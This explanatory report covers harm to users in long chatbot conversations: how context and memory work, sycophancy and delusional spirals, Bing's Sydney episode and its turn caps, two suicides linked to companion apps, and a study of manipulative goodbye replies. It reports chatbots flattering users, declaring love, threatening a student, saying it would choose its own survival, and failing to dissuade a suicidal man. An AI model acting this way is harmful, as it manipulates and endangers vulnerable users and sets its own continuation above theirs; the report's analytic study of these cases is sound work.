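# Harm to users in long chatbot conversations: cases, explanations and responses

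## Long conversations, and how harm in them is documented

Since 2023, users, families, journalists and courts have documented cases in which a person talked with a chatbot for weeks or months and came to harm: delusion, isolation, suicide, or violence against others. Most of these conversations began with ordinary topics, such as homework or office work, and drifted towards private troubles or grand ideas. In many of the published conversations, the chatbot affirmed beliefs or feelings that a friend might have questioned.

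The chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text they receive. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Others are companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, which companies sell as a friend, partner or character. Personal use of both is common. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites national surveys in which 16% of US adults said they had used AI for social companionship and 24% said they had used chatbots for mental health. Such use can help people. In a randomised trial the paper also cites, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. Nobody knows what share of heavy users is harmed.

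### How a chatbot carries on a conversation

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. OpenAI describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless" in its developer documentation. To hold a conversation, the application has to send the model all the user's earlier messages and the model's replies, followed by the new message. *Keeping track of information*, a University of Cambridge teaching page for programmers, gives an example in which a programmer asks a model to expand on "point 1" of its last answer but leaves out the history. The model's reply is a question about which point 1 the programmer means.

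The context window is the text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". A turn is one user message and the reply to it. At each turn, the model takes in the new message along with all the earlier messages and replies.

The chatbot's earlier replies therefore help to shape its later ones. If a chatbot calls a user's theory a breakthrough at turn 40, then at turn 41 the model has to continue a transcript in which an assistant has already praised the theory. It may still reverse itself, but nothing in the procedure makes it check the praise. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether length alone makes replies worse.

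GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that appears most often in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, has a context window of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel; Claude models have windows of 200,000 or a million tokens. When a conversation outgrows the window, the chat application may drop the oldest text or replace early passages with a summary. A correction from the first day may then be missing from the model's input, even though the user can still scroll up and read it. Anthropic warns that even within the window, accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, an effect that engineers call context rot.

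### Three meanings of "long"

Accounts of these cases use "long" in three senses. A long context window means that the model can take in a lot of text at once, though a user may enter only a one-line question. A long conversation is a single exchange of hundreds of turns, which stays in the model's input until the context window fills. Long use means weeks or months of separate conversations with the same chatbot, each of which may be short.

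The best collection of logs so far mostly records long use. Moore and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm, an average of about 250 conversations per user. The median conversation had only 14 messages, or seven turns, but the mean was about 82 because a minority of conversations were very long.

Memory, a product feature that carries information from past conversations into new ones, can connect these separate chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a product announcement from 2026, describes how the feature developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024 the chatbot could save notes, mostly when given a clear cue such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 it began to draw on past chats beyond those notes, using a background process that picked out what to keep. The 2026 version combines material from many conversations and updates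 it over time. The date of a case therefore affects what a new chat could carry over. In January 2025 a new ChatGPT chat had only the user's saved notes, if there were any, but by that summer it could also draw on what the user had said in old chats.

ChatGPT's memory feature does not retain every detail, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Some users also carry context between conversations by hand. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into successive conversations, revising it as they went. A cap on the number of turns would shorten individual conversations, but context could still carry over between them in these ways.

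### Words for what goes wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues trace it to training on human feedback, because users often reward answers they find agreeable (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, 2026). Researchers' definitions vary, so any percentage of "sycophantic" messages depends a good deal on the definition used. Moore and colleagues, for example, count even a summary that reflects the user's own statements back, which a good listener also offers.

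Emotional manipulation is influence that works through guilt, affection, fear or dependence instead of reasons, as when a chatbot responds to a goodbye by reproaching the user for leaving it alone. Coercion is pressure by threats, commands or claims that the user has no other choice. An example is a chatbot telling someone that he must act tonight or lose everything. Both terms describe the text and the pressure it puts on a reader, without implying that the chatbot intends anything.

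The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, adds that the person's culture does not share the belief. Someone who believes for three weeks that he has made a great discovery, then consults an expert and gives the idea up, has been badly misled, but a psychiatrist might not call him deluded because his belief was not fixed. Readers of a chat log often cannot tell whether a user's belief was fixed, because the log may contain no serious attempt to change the user's mind.

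A delusional spiral is a sequence in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false claims over many turns. Chandra and colleagues define it mathematically, for use in simulation, as a rise in the user's confidence in a false claim from round to round. They call a spiral catastrophic if that confidence reaches 99% within a conversation of 100 rounds. Their definition applies whether or not the user has a mental illness.

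The press has preferred the term "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and trouble with daily functioning, as well as false beliefs. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) compared the reported cases with the standard symptom lists and found that delusions were the main symptom. These delusions are usually about a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, or a love that the user believes the AI returns. Reports of hallucinations are rare, and some of them involve people who had gone without sleep. Moore and colleagues therefore use the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom without specifying a diagnosis.

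Psychiatrists might still have reasons to adopt such a diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a recognised category would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbot use and give researchers common criteria for counting cases. They also think the reported delusions differ from older delusions about technology because the technology now contributes to their content. But existing diagnoses such as acute and transient psychotic disorder may already fit, with the chatbot as one stress among others, and the popular label carries stigma. The label also implies that chatbots cause psychosis, although it is still disputed whether they cause it, worsen it, or only supply its subject matter.

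### The evidence, from logs to simulations

The six kinds of evidence on these cases are full logs, excerpts in legal complaints, interviews, clinical notes, company counts and simulations, ordered from the most to the least direct record of what a real user and a chatbot said to each other. The order would be different for questions of cause, because only a simulation or an experiment lets a researcher change one factor while holding the others constant.

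A full log preserves both sides' words in order, so a reader can see who first raised an idea, what the chatbot replied, and whether a safeguard (any training, filter or product rule meant to stop harmful replies or direct a user to help) took effect. However, Moore and colleagues caution that logs often omit part of a user's history with chatbots, and they had almost no diagnoses or medical outcomes to compare with their logs. Their participants volunteered, many through a support group, and the team left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Researchers can use the study to describe harmful conversations, but without a comparison group of untroubled heavy users, they cannot use it to measure how much harmless ones differ. Collections of this size also require a classifier, a program that labels messages, and classifiers make mistakes. Two researchers read 133 messages that the team's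 classifier had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed 82 of them.

Excerpts in a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, rank lower because the plaintiff has chosen them to support allegations that a court has yet to test. The suit over Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, shows how much the selection matters. Fortune (2025) reported that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI countered in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In a public statement, OpenAI objected that the complaint used "selective portions of his chats that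 require more context".

All of these numbers could be correct at once. A tally of mentions counts both a reply that urges a boy to call a crisis line and one that encourages him, and a tally of referrals to help leaves out what the chatbot wrote in between. The full transcripts might resolve much of this, but OpenAI submitted them to the court under seal, The Decoder reported, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

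Interviews with users and relatives provide information that transcripts lack, such as how the person slept, whether he kept his job and what he was like before he used the chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant, started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues, drawing on press reports, note that he had no prior history of mental illness, which is very important to any argument about cause and which his chats alone could not establish. But people reconstruct a bad period after they have settled on an explanation for it, and relatives know only the part they saw. Interviews are most convincing when someone has compared them with chat logs. Moore and colleagues report that interviews with many of their participants corroborated the logs, and that journalists had independently confirmed real-life events behind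 some of the chats.

Clinical notes come from a trained observer and often include a diagnosis, but few come with a transcript. A review of psychiatric records by Olsen and colleagues, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients whose notes indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That number depends on which doctors thought to ask and what patients chose to tell them. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to take a "technological history" as routinely as they ask about drugs. Psychiatrists would ask which chatbots the patient uses, for how many hours, whether at night, and whether the patient will let them read the conversations. Au Yeung and colleagues also note that the published cases come overwhelmingly from English-speaking, high-income settings.

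Only companies can count cases across all their users. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million users (roughly 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated these figures. The figures also don't show whether chatbots were the cause, since any population of that size includes many people who are psychotic or suicidal for unrelated reasons. Chandra and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed in this way, had documented almost 300 cases, and they put the number of deaths linked to serious cases at 14 or more. These counts cover only people who came forward or whom reporters found, and there is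 no matching figure for people who used a chatbot as heavily and came to no harm.

Simulations are the least direct evidence. In some, researchers write messages in the voice of a troubled user, send them to a real model and grade the replies. This tests the chatbot but not its effect on anyone. OpenAI has described evaluations of this type that imitate extended conversations about mental health. In other simulations, the user is a mathematical model. Chandra and colleagues modelled a perfectly rational person who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, and varied how often the chatbot told her what she wanted to hear. Catastrophic spirals became more common as sycophancy increased. The result makes it credible that sycophancy contributes to spirals, and it comes from a controlled comparison, which isn't possible with court files or hospital records. It can't be used to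 estimate how often real people spiral, because the researchers chose the starting beliefs, the strength of the evidence and the length of the conversation.

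## Bing's Sydney persona and the limit on turns, 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Over the next ten days, testers published exchanges in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or professed love. The best known is a conversation of about two hours with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. On 17 February Microsoft limited every conversation to five turns.

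The chatbot ran on GPT-4 a month before OpenAI released that model to the public. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on the product's safeguards, lists what the model received each time a user wrote: the new message, the recent conversation, the top web search results and a set of hidden instructions called the metaprompt. The metaprompt included the name Sydney and an instruction to keep it confidential. Pringle (2023) explained in *‘I want to be alive 😈’* that Sydney was the developers' code name for the project. The press soon used the name for the persona that appeared in the strangest conversations.

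### Kevin Roose's conversation

Roose had earlier written favourably about the new Bing. He started the conversation late on 14 February, after seeing screenshots of odd exchanges, to find out how far the chatbot would go. In an interview with the podcast host Thompson (2023), he recalled beginning with its capabilities. He asked which abilities it wished it had, and they went on to discuss the limits on what it could do. The replies were sometimes emotional but stayed within the rules. The chatbot wrote that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry" and that it had refused to make jokes about people's religion or disability.

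The conversation first changed when Roose described Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked the chatbot about its own. It replied with a monologue about wanting to be free, powerful and alive, and to "escape the chatbox". He then asked what destructive acts this shadow self might carry out. The chatbot listed hacking websites, deleting data and spreading false content, and Roose recalled that it also mentioned stealing nuclear secrets and releasing a deadly virus. It then accused him of manipulating it with his questions.

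The chatbot had kept to the subjects Roose chose until it declared its love for him. *Microsoft hits the publicity jackpot with unhinged Bing* (Bicheno, 2023) reports that it asked whether it could share a secret, gave its name as Sydney, and added, "apparently unprompted", that it was in love with him. It probably called the name a secret because the metaprompt marked it as confidential. The declaration of love is harder to explain. The chatbot said it loved Roose because he was the first person to listen to it, and Fortune (2023) quoted the questions that followed: "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?"

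Roose answered that he was happily married. "You're married, but you're not happy," the chatbot replied. It later told him that he and his wife did not love each other and that he should be with Sydney instead. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), an American public radio report, says the chatbot gave a sensible list of things to consider when choosing a rake, then wrote, "I just want to love you." Such declarations filled roughly the last third of the conversation, until Roose gave up and closed it.

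The messages about his marriage are emotional manipulation in the sense used here, because the chatbot pressed him with affection and with claims about his feelings that he had already denied. They are not sycophancy, because the chatbot contradicted him about his own marriage instead of agreeing that it was happy. In many later cases, the chatbot agreed too readily.

Roose called the experience "extremely disturbing" on his podcast and said he lost a night's sleep over it. Nobody has reported any lasting harm to him. He was a journalist probing a new product, he knew what kind of program it was, and he didn't believe what it told him about his wife. His transcript is therefore good evidence of what a chatbot could write after an hour or two of pressing questions, but it is weak evidence about injury because it can't show how the same messages would have affected someone lonely or inclined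 to believe them.

### A threat to a student

On the same day, Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, asked Bing what it knew about him after joking with friends about what AI systems might think of them. Five days earlier, he had coaxed the chatbot into revealing what appeared to be its hidden rules and had posted a screenshot on Twitter. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* reports that the chatbot correctly listed his public details, then called him talented and curious but also "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It warned him that it did not want to harm him or be harmed by him, and ended with a smiley. Screenshots in Tangermann's *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* show that the chatbot also said that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would "probably choose my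 own".

Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel in danger, because the chatbot could do so little. But he was scared that more capable systems might behave the same way. Like Roose, he had set out to test the product.

The Times published Roose's conversation in full, so readers can see what he asked before each reply. Most other exchanges from that week survive as screenshots that users chose to post. In one, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told a person who corrected it, "You have been a bad user." The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, which carried the Washington Post's reporting, noted that the Post could not independently verify some of this material.

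### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft gave its account in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, on 15 February, the day after both conversations and a day before the Times published Roose's. It reported that in "extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone. Microsoft's explanation was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the user's messages. The company thought the second problem took "a lot of prompting" and that most people would never encounter it. It also mentioned that a few testers had held two-hour sessions.

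Microsoft introduced the two causes with "we believe." Its post included no measurements relevant to either one, and the company published no comparison of replies at turn 5 and turn 25. Other researchers later ran controlled experiments on whether longer conversations make models worse.

The idea that the model copied the user's tone fits the shadow-self passage fairly well, since Roose asked for dark desires and the chatbot supplied them. It explains the declaration of love less well, because by his own account only the chatbot expressed romantic feelings. The chatbot's earlier replies may matter more here, since the first declaration stayed in the text that the model had to continue. The question about the rake added a few lines on gardening to that text but left the declarations in place. This would explain why the chatbot gave a useful answer and then immediately returned to declaring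 its love, although testing this would require rerunning the conversation without the declarations.

The length of the conversation does not explain the threat to von Hagen, at least in TIME's account, because the chatbot made the threat in the same reply as it gave the facts about him. The threat more likely stemmed from web search results, which were part of the model's input. A search for his name would have turned up his post about the chatbot's secret rules. Something similar may have happened to Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter. The chatbot complained to him about past news coverage of its errors before it insulted his looks and compared him to Hitler.

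Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told public radio that the model seemed to have learned from some dark corners of the internet. His suggestion is compatible with Microsoft's, since the model could have learned hostile or lovesick language in training and a particular conversation could then have prompted it.

Narayanan also thought that Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, replied to such criticism that the reported problems were "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers, and that a company can find only so much in a laboratory. He added that Microsoft had not expected people to talk to Bing for hours about personal matters. But the company had received some warning about the chatbot's manner. Fortune reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch. In November 2022, one of them complained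 on Microsoft's support forum and posted an exchange where it called the user "irrelevant and doomed".

### From 5 turns to 30

At first Microsoft considered a limit on conversation length, a way to restart a conversation and a control for the chatbot's tone, according to Fortune. It introduced the limit first. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* set a maximum of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), a report on OnMSFT, dates the change to 17 February. After the fifth turn, the application prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the old session from the model's context. Roose later recalled an earlier limit of about 11 replies, but Microsoft's post does not mention one.

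Users objected, and Microsoft began to relax the limit within days. On 21 February it allowed 6 turns per session and 60 per day. It also promised to "bring back longer chats" (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). The daily limit soon rose to 100, and ordinary searches stopped counting towards it (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*). On 8 March, Mehdi announced 10 turns per session and 120 per day, citing "steady progress" by the engineers (Digital Trends, 2023). The limits then rose to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*), and had reached 20 and 200 by 31 March (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023). The session limit eventually rose to 30.

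Six weeks after the first cap, Microsoft again allowed sessions to run past 15 questions, the length at which it had found problems. The company may have improved the model enough to make this safe, as Mehdi implied, but it published no test results with the new limits. In its April paper, Microsoft still described "conversational drift" in very long sessions as a problem and said it was evaluating other approaches.

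### The cap as a remedy

A great advantage of a limit on turns is that it does not depend on recognising when a conversation is going wrong. Enforcing it only requires counting turns, while a classifier has to distinguish a threat from a joke, or a delusion from the plot of a novel, and will sometimes fail. If the trouble begins at around 15 questions, a limit of 5 prevents all of it.

It is hard to tell how much the cap achieved, because Microsoft made other changes in the same days. The chatbot began to decline many questions with a stock apology, saying it preferred not to continue the conversation. Roose found that it would no longer discuss its feelings, rules or programming. If he had asked the shadow-self question again at the end of February, the chatbot probably would not have answered, even without a limit on turns.

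The cap also ended harmless long conversations. Microsoft justified the first limit by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages make 25 turns, and the company did not disclose how many conversations lasted between 5 and 25 turns. Someone planning a trip or working through a difficult subject had to start a new conversation at the sixth question and explain everything again. Two days before the cap, Microsoft had praised the use of chat for "more general discovery of the world, and for social entertainment", and both tend to need more than five turns. Later measures, such as reminders to take a break, interrupt users without ending the conversation.

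The limit did even less to restrict repeated use. At 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a user could hold ten full sessions a day indefinitely, and the limits of 20 and 200 allowed ten sessions four times as long. The limit was reasonable for a search engine whose model became confused in long sessions, but it would not have protected people like the 19 harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, because most of their conversations ended within 10 turns.

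Clearing the context makes each session start afresh unless something brings the old material back. Memory features now do this by design. In von Hagen's case, an ordinary web search was probably enough. He had published the chatbot's rules on 9 February, and when he asked it a new question about himself on 14 February, it responded with a warning about what he had done.

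## Companion apps: two deaths and a study of goodbye messages

Companion apps encourage the long personal conversations that surprised Microsoft, and their users can return to the same character every day for months. Two suicides brought these apps to public attention. A Belgian man died in early 2023 after talking to a character on Chai for six weeks, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after using Character.AI for ten months.

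### The Belgian man and Eliza

Chai offers users a feed of characters to chat with, and in 2023 its default character was called Eliza. The case became known through *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an interview with the man's widow in the Belgian newspaper La Libre. The paper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their children. It read the conversations, which Pierre had saved on his computer and phone, but published only extracts.

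Pierre was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. About two years before his death he became anxious about climate change. He put his doctorate aside after disappointing results, read everything he could find about the climate, withdrew from his family and became very religious. Claire recalled that he no longer saw any human solution and placed all his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. About a year before he died, long before he discovered the chatbot, she pressed him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him there or prescribe treatment.

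Pierre's conversations with Eliza began with overpopulation, the limits of economic growth and what new technology could do about them. La Libre found that the chatbot went along with his reasoning almost every time and never contradicted him, which is sycophancy. It also told him, when he worried about what would become of his wife and children, "They are dead." It said it felt he loved it more than Claire, and that it would stay with him "forever". Sydney had made a similar claim about Kevin Roose's marriage, but Roose was testing a product and did not believe it. Pierre had made the chatbot his confidante and, according to Claire, turned to it morning and evening.

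He eventually offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence. In the last exchange the newspaper published, the chatbot asked why he had not done it sooner if he wanted to die, and whether he still wanted to join it. He told the chatbot that he had once taken a Bible verse as a sign from it. The chatbot did nothing to dissuade him, according to La Libre.

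The most quoted message is "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." The Markup (2023) presented it as the chatbot's response when he expressed suicidal thoughts, which would make it encouragement to kill himself. La Libre places it shortly after the question of whether he loved Claire or Eliza more, so it could be a declaration of love that he later came to read as an invitation. Nobody can tell which account is right without the full log.

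Claire is convinced that her husband would be alive without the chatbot, and the psychiatrist he saw occasionally agreed, La Libre reported. Both knew him, and the escalation during those six weeks supports their view. But his anxiety, isolation and religious hopes began before he turned to the chatbot. La Libre wrote that he learned from Eliza to believe that artificial intelligence would save the planet, though Claire said he had already placed his hopes in it. The chatbot more likely strengthened this belief and added a bargain to it.

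Chai responded by showing an informational text beneath the chat whenever a user raised a potentially unsafe subject. Three years later, in March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator reported that the app did not refer users to any source of help when it detected signs of self-harm in their messages.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people build characters, many of them taken from films and television, and publish them for others to talk to. Setzer started using it in April 2023, when he turned 14. By May, his mother, Megan Garcia, noticed that he had become withdrawn. He left his school's junior varsity basketball team and fell asleep in class. According to The London Economic's report on the lawsuit, a therapist he saw in November diagnosed him with anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and advised him to spend less time on social media. The therapist did not know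 that he used Character.AI. Garcia learned of his relationship with a chatbot only after his death, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

Most of what the public knows about his messages comes from the complaint that Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024) filed for Garcia against the company, its two founders and Google. According to FOX 13 News' *Character.AI lawsuit*, he had exchanged messages for months with several characters from the television series *Game of Thrones* and gave himself names inspired by it. He was closest to Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. Payne wrote for the Associated Press that the complaint describes highly sexualised conversations and a boy who openly discussed his suicidal thoughts with the chatbot.

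The family's lawyers also allege, in a summary by Tech Justice Law, that a character urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with "other women". If true, this would be emotional manipulation in the sense used here. They further allege that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, no meaningful safeguard took effect, and the chatbot repeatedly brought the conversation back to suicide and to "shifting", an online idea that a person can move into another reality.

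The Independent published the last exchange as quoted in the complaint. Setzer promised to come home to Dany, and the chatbot replied, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He asked what it would say if he told it he could come home right now. It answered, "Please do, my sweet king," moments before he died.

On their own, these two replies are ordinary romantic lines that a model could easily produce while continuing a love scene, without any connection to death. Their meaning depends on what he had written before. If his talk of suicide was still in the context window, the model had enough information to treat "come home right now" as a warning. If that text had dropped out, or if he had written it to a different character, a safeguard outside the conversation would have had to link the message to it. A filter that checked each message separately would probably have passed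 the whole exchange.

By his mother's account, Setzer had loved sports and done well at school for years, but his behaviour began to change within about a month of his first using the app. That timing is consistent with harm from the app, but also with a boy who sought it out because he was already struggling. His falling grades and poor sleep may then have made things worse. Nobody around him could compare the two explanations at the time because nobody knew about the chatbot. A question about chatbot use, which Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to ask, might have revealed it in November.

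Character.AI has said it takes safety seriously, and it announced new restrictions for minors on the day Garcia sued. In early 2026, the company and Google agreed to settle her suit and several others, so her allegations have not gone to trial.

### Continuity without a large context window

Neither relationship depended on a large context window. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported that Eliza ran on GPT-J, an open-source model, although La Libre's introduction had mentioned ChatGPT technology. GPT-J's context window, as released, holds 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and GPT-4o's is more than 60 times as large. A single evening of conversation could fill GPT-J's window, so after a few days the model's input would have included almost none of the early discussions about growth and population, unless Chai's software reinserted them.

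The published extracts may show a sign of this. In the last exchange, the chatbot asked Pierre whether he had been suicidal before, although he had apparently already offered to sacrifice himself. The model may have produced this question because it lacked the earlier conversations, but it could also have done so with access to them.

Setzer's messages were spread over ten months and at least four characters, so no single conversation contained the whole relationship. Character.AI's characters also need little history to seem consistent. A character's creator writes a greeting and a description of its personality, and the model can play the part from that description in any new chat. The user remembers the earlier chats, and if he opens a new one by telling the character that he loves and misses it, that one line puts the relationship back into the model's input.

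These cases therefore involve long use, unlike Roose's two hours with Sydney. A cap on the number of turns in a conversation would not have kept Pierre or Setzer from returning to the same character. A better memory might have kept their suicidal statements available to a safeguard, but it would also have preserved the love story, so it would not necessarily have protected them.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

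Grieving relatives and their lawyers brought these messages to light, so the extracts don't show how common such messages are. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors, systematically measured manipulative replies from companion apps when users say goodbye, then tested the effects of those replies in experiments. In a preliminary study of three apps, nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and users were more likely to do so after longer conversations.

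The researchers audited six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They had a GPT model play the user. It exchanged four pairs of casual messages with a companion, then sent a farewell the researchers had written, such as "I think I'll log off now." They opened a new account or a fresh conversation each time and collected 200 replies from each app. The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", although no real users were saying goodbye. Two people then checked each reply for manipulation and agreed almost perfectly.

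They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced none. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. A 2026 summary in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* still gives the result as "over one-third".

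The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. They tested five on people, leaving out replies that carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The table shows results from the audit and two of the experiments. The shares in the first column of figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
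|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
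| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The reply continues the conversation | 3.2% | – | – | – |

The figures for messages and seconds come from an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each talked for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral goodbye or one of the five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. They did not know that the researchers would pay them extra for the added time.

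All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's widely repeated claim of "up to 14x" more engagement refers to the reply hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which raised the average number of further messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The ratio is large because hardly anyone writes again after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic gained about three messages and 80 seconds.

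Many of those messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had replied to a manipulative farewell, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they were leaving. About 43% of the participants answered politely, and some reassured Jessie as they left. Participants pushed back most often against the reply in which Jessie grabbed the user's arm, to which about a third reacted negatively. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?"

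Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Those who felt angrier tended to send more messages and words but did not stay longer, which is consistent with a brief protest. Curiosity explained why people kept engaging after a reply that hinted at something more to come. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the extra engagement. The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence that the replies increased engagement, because the researchers randomly assigned only the replies, not the feelings.

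According to the 2026 summary, curiosity was less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceived an intention to manipulate them. If that holds outside the laboratory, teaching users to recognise the tactic could protect them somewhat.

The researchers tested the "one more thing" reply again on 1,160 people, after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat, to see whether a longer conversation makes it easier to keep users from leaving. The reply worked equally well in both groups. In the audit, the apps had produced their manipulative replies after only four exchanges. This kind of manipulation therefore doesn't require a full context window or an established relationship. The researchers allow that guilt might work better on people who have grown attached over a much longer period. Pierre and Setzer had weeks or months to grow attached, so a 15-minute chat is a poor model of their situation.

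The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a single goodbye and reply from a fictional app and imagined using it. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made them much more inclined to stop using the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally liable. Pressure to respond also made them more inclined to stop using it. The "one more thing" reply had none of these effects, although it was the best at keeping people in the chat. A company that judged its replies by time spent and complaints received would therefore have reason to keep it. But participants only stated what they would do with a fictional app, and a user who has had a companion for a year might react differently.

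The audit also does not show whether anyone at these companies wanted such replies. De Freitas and his co-authors suggest several possible sources, including instructions from developers and side effects of training. They take the absence of such replies on Flourish as evidence that a company's aims matter, but Flourish is one app and may also differ from the others in its model and its users. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users may have chosen some of these because they were possessive or dramatic. In that case, some users want such replies, though that would not make the replies harmless. None of the experiments measured psychological harm or included adolescents, and researchers have had to use trials lasting weeks to study effects on loneliness and dependence.

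### Character.AI's changes for minors

On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced restrictions meant to block sexual dialogue with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December 2024 the company added a separate model for users under 18, filters on what they wrote and received, clearer notices that characters are not real people, and a notification after an hour of continuous use. It later gave parents reports on their children's activity and time on the app.

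On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and reduced that limit as the date approached, Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers could still use characters to make videos, stories and streams. The company also announced new age checks and funding for an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab. It referred to questions from regulators and an "evolving landscape around AI and teens", according to a summary by MLex (2025).

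Unlike Microsoft's cap on turns, the ban also stops repeated use, but it works only if the company knows who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks the day after the announcement. The ban would have covered Setzer if the checks had identified him as a minor, but not an adult such as Pierre.

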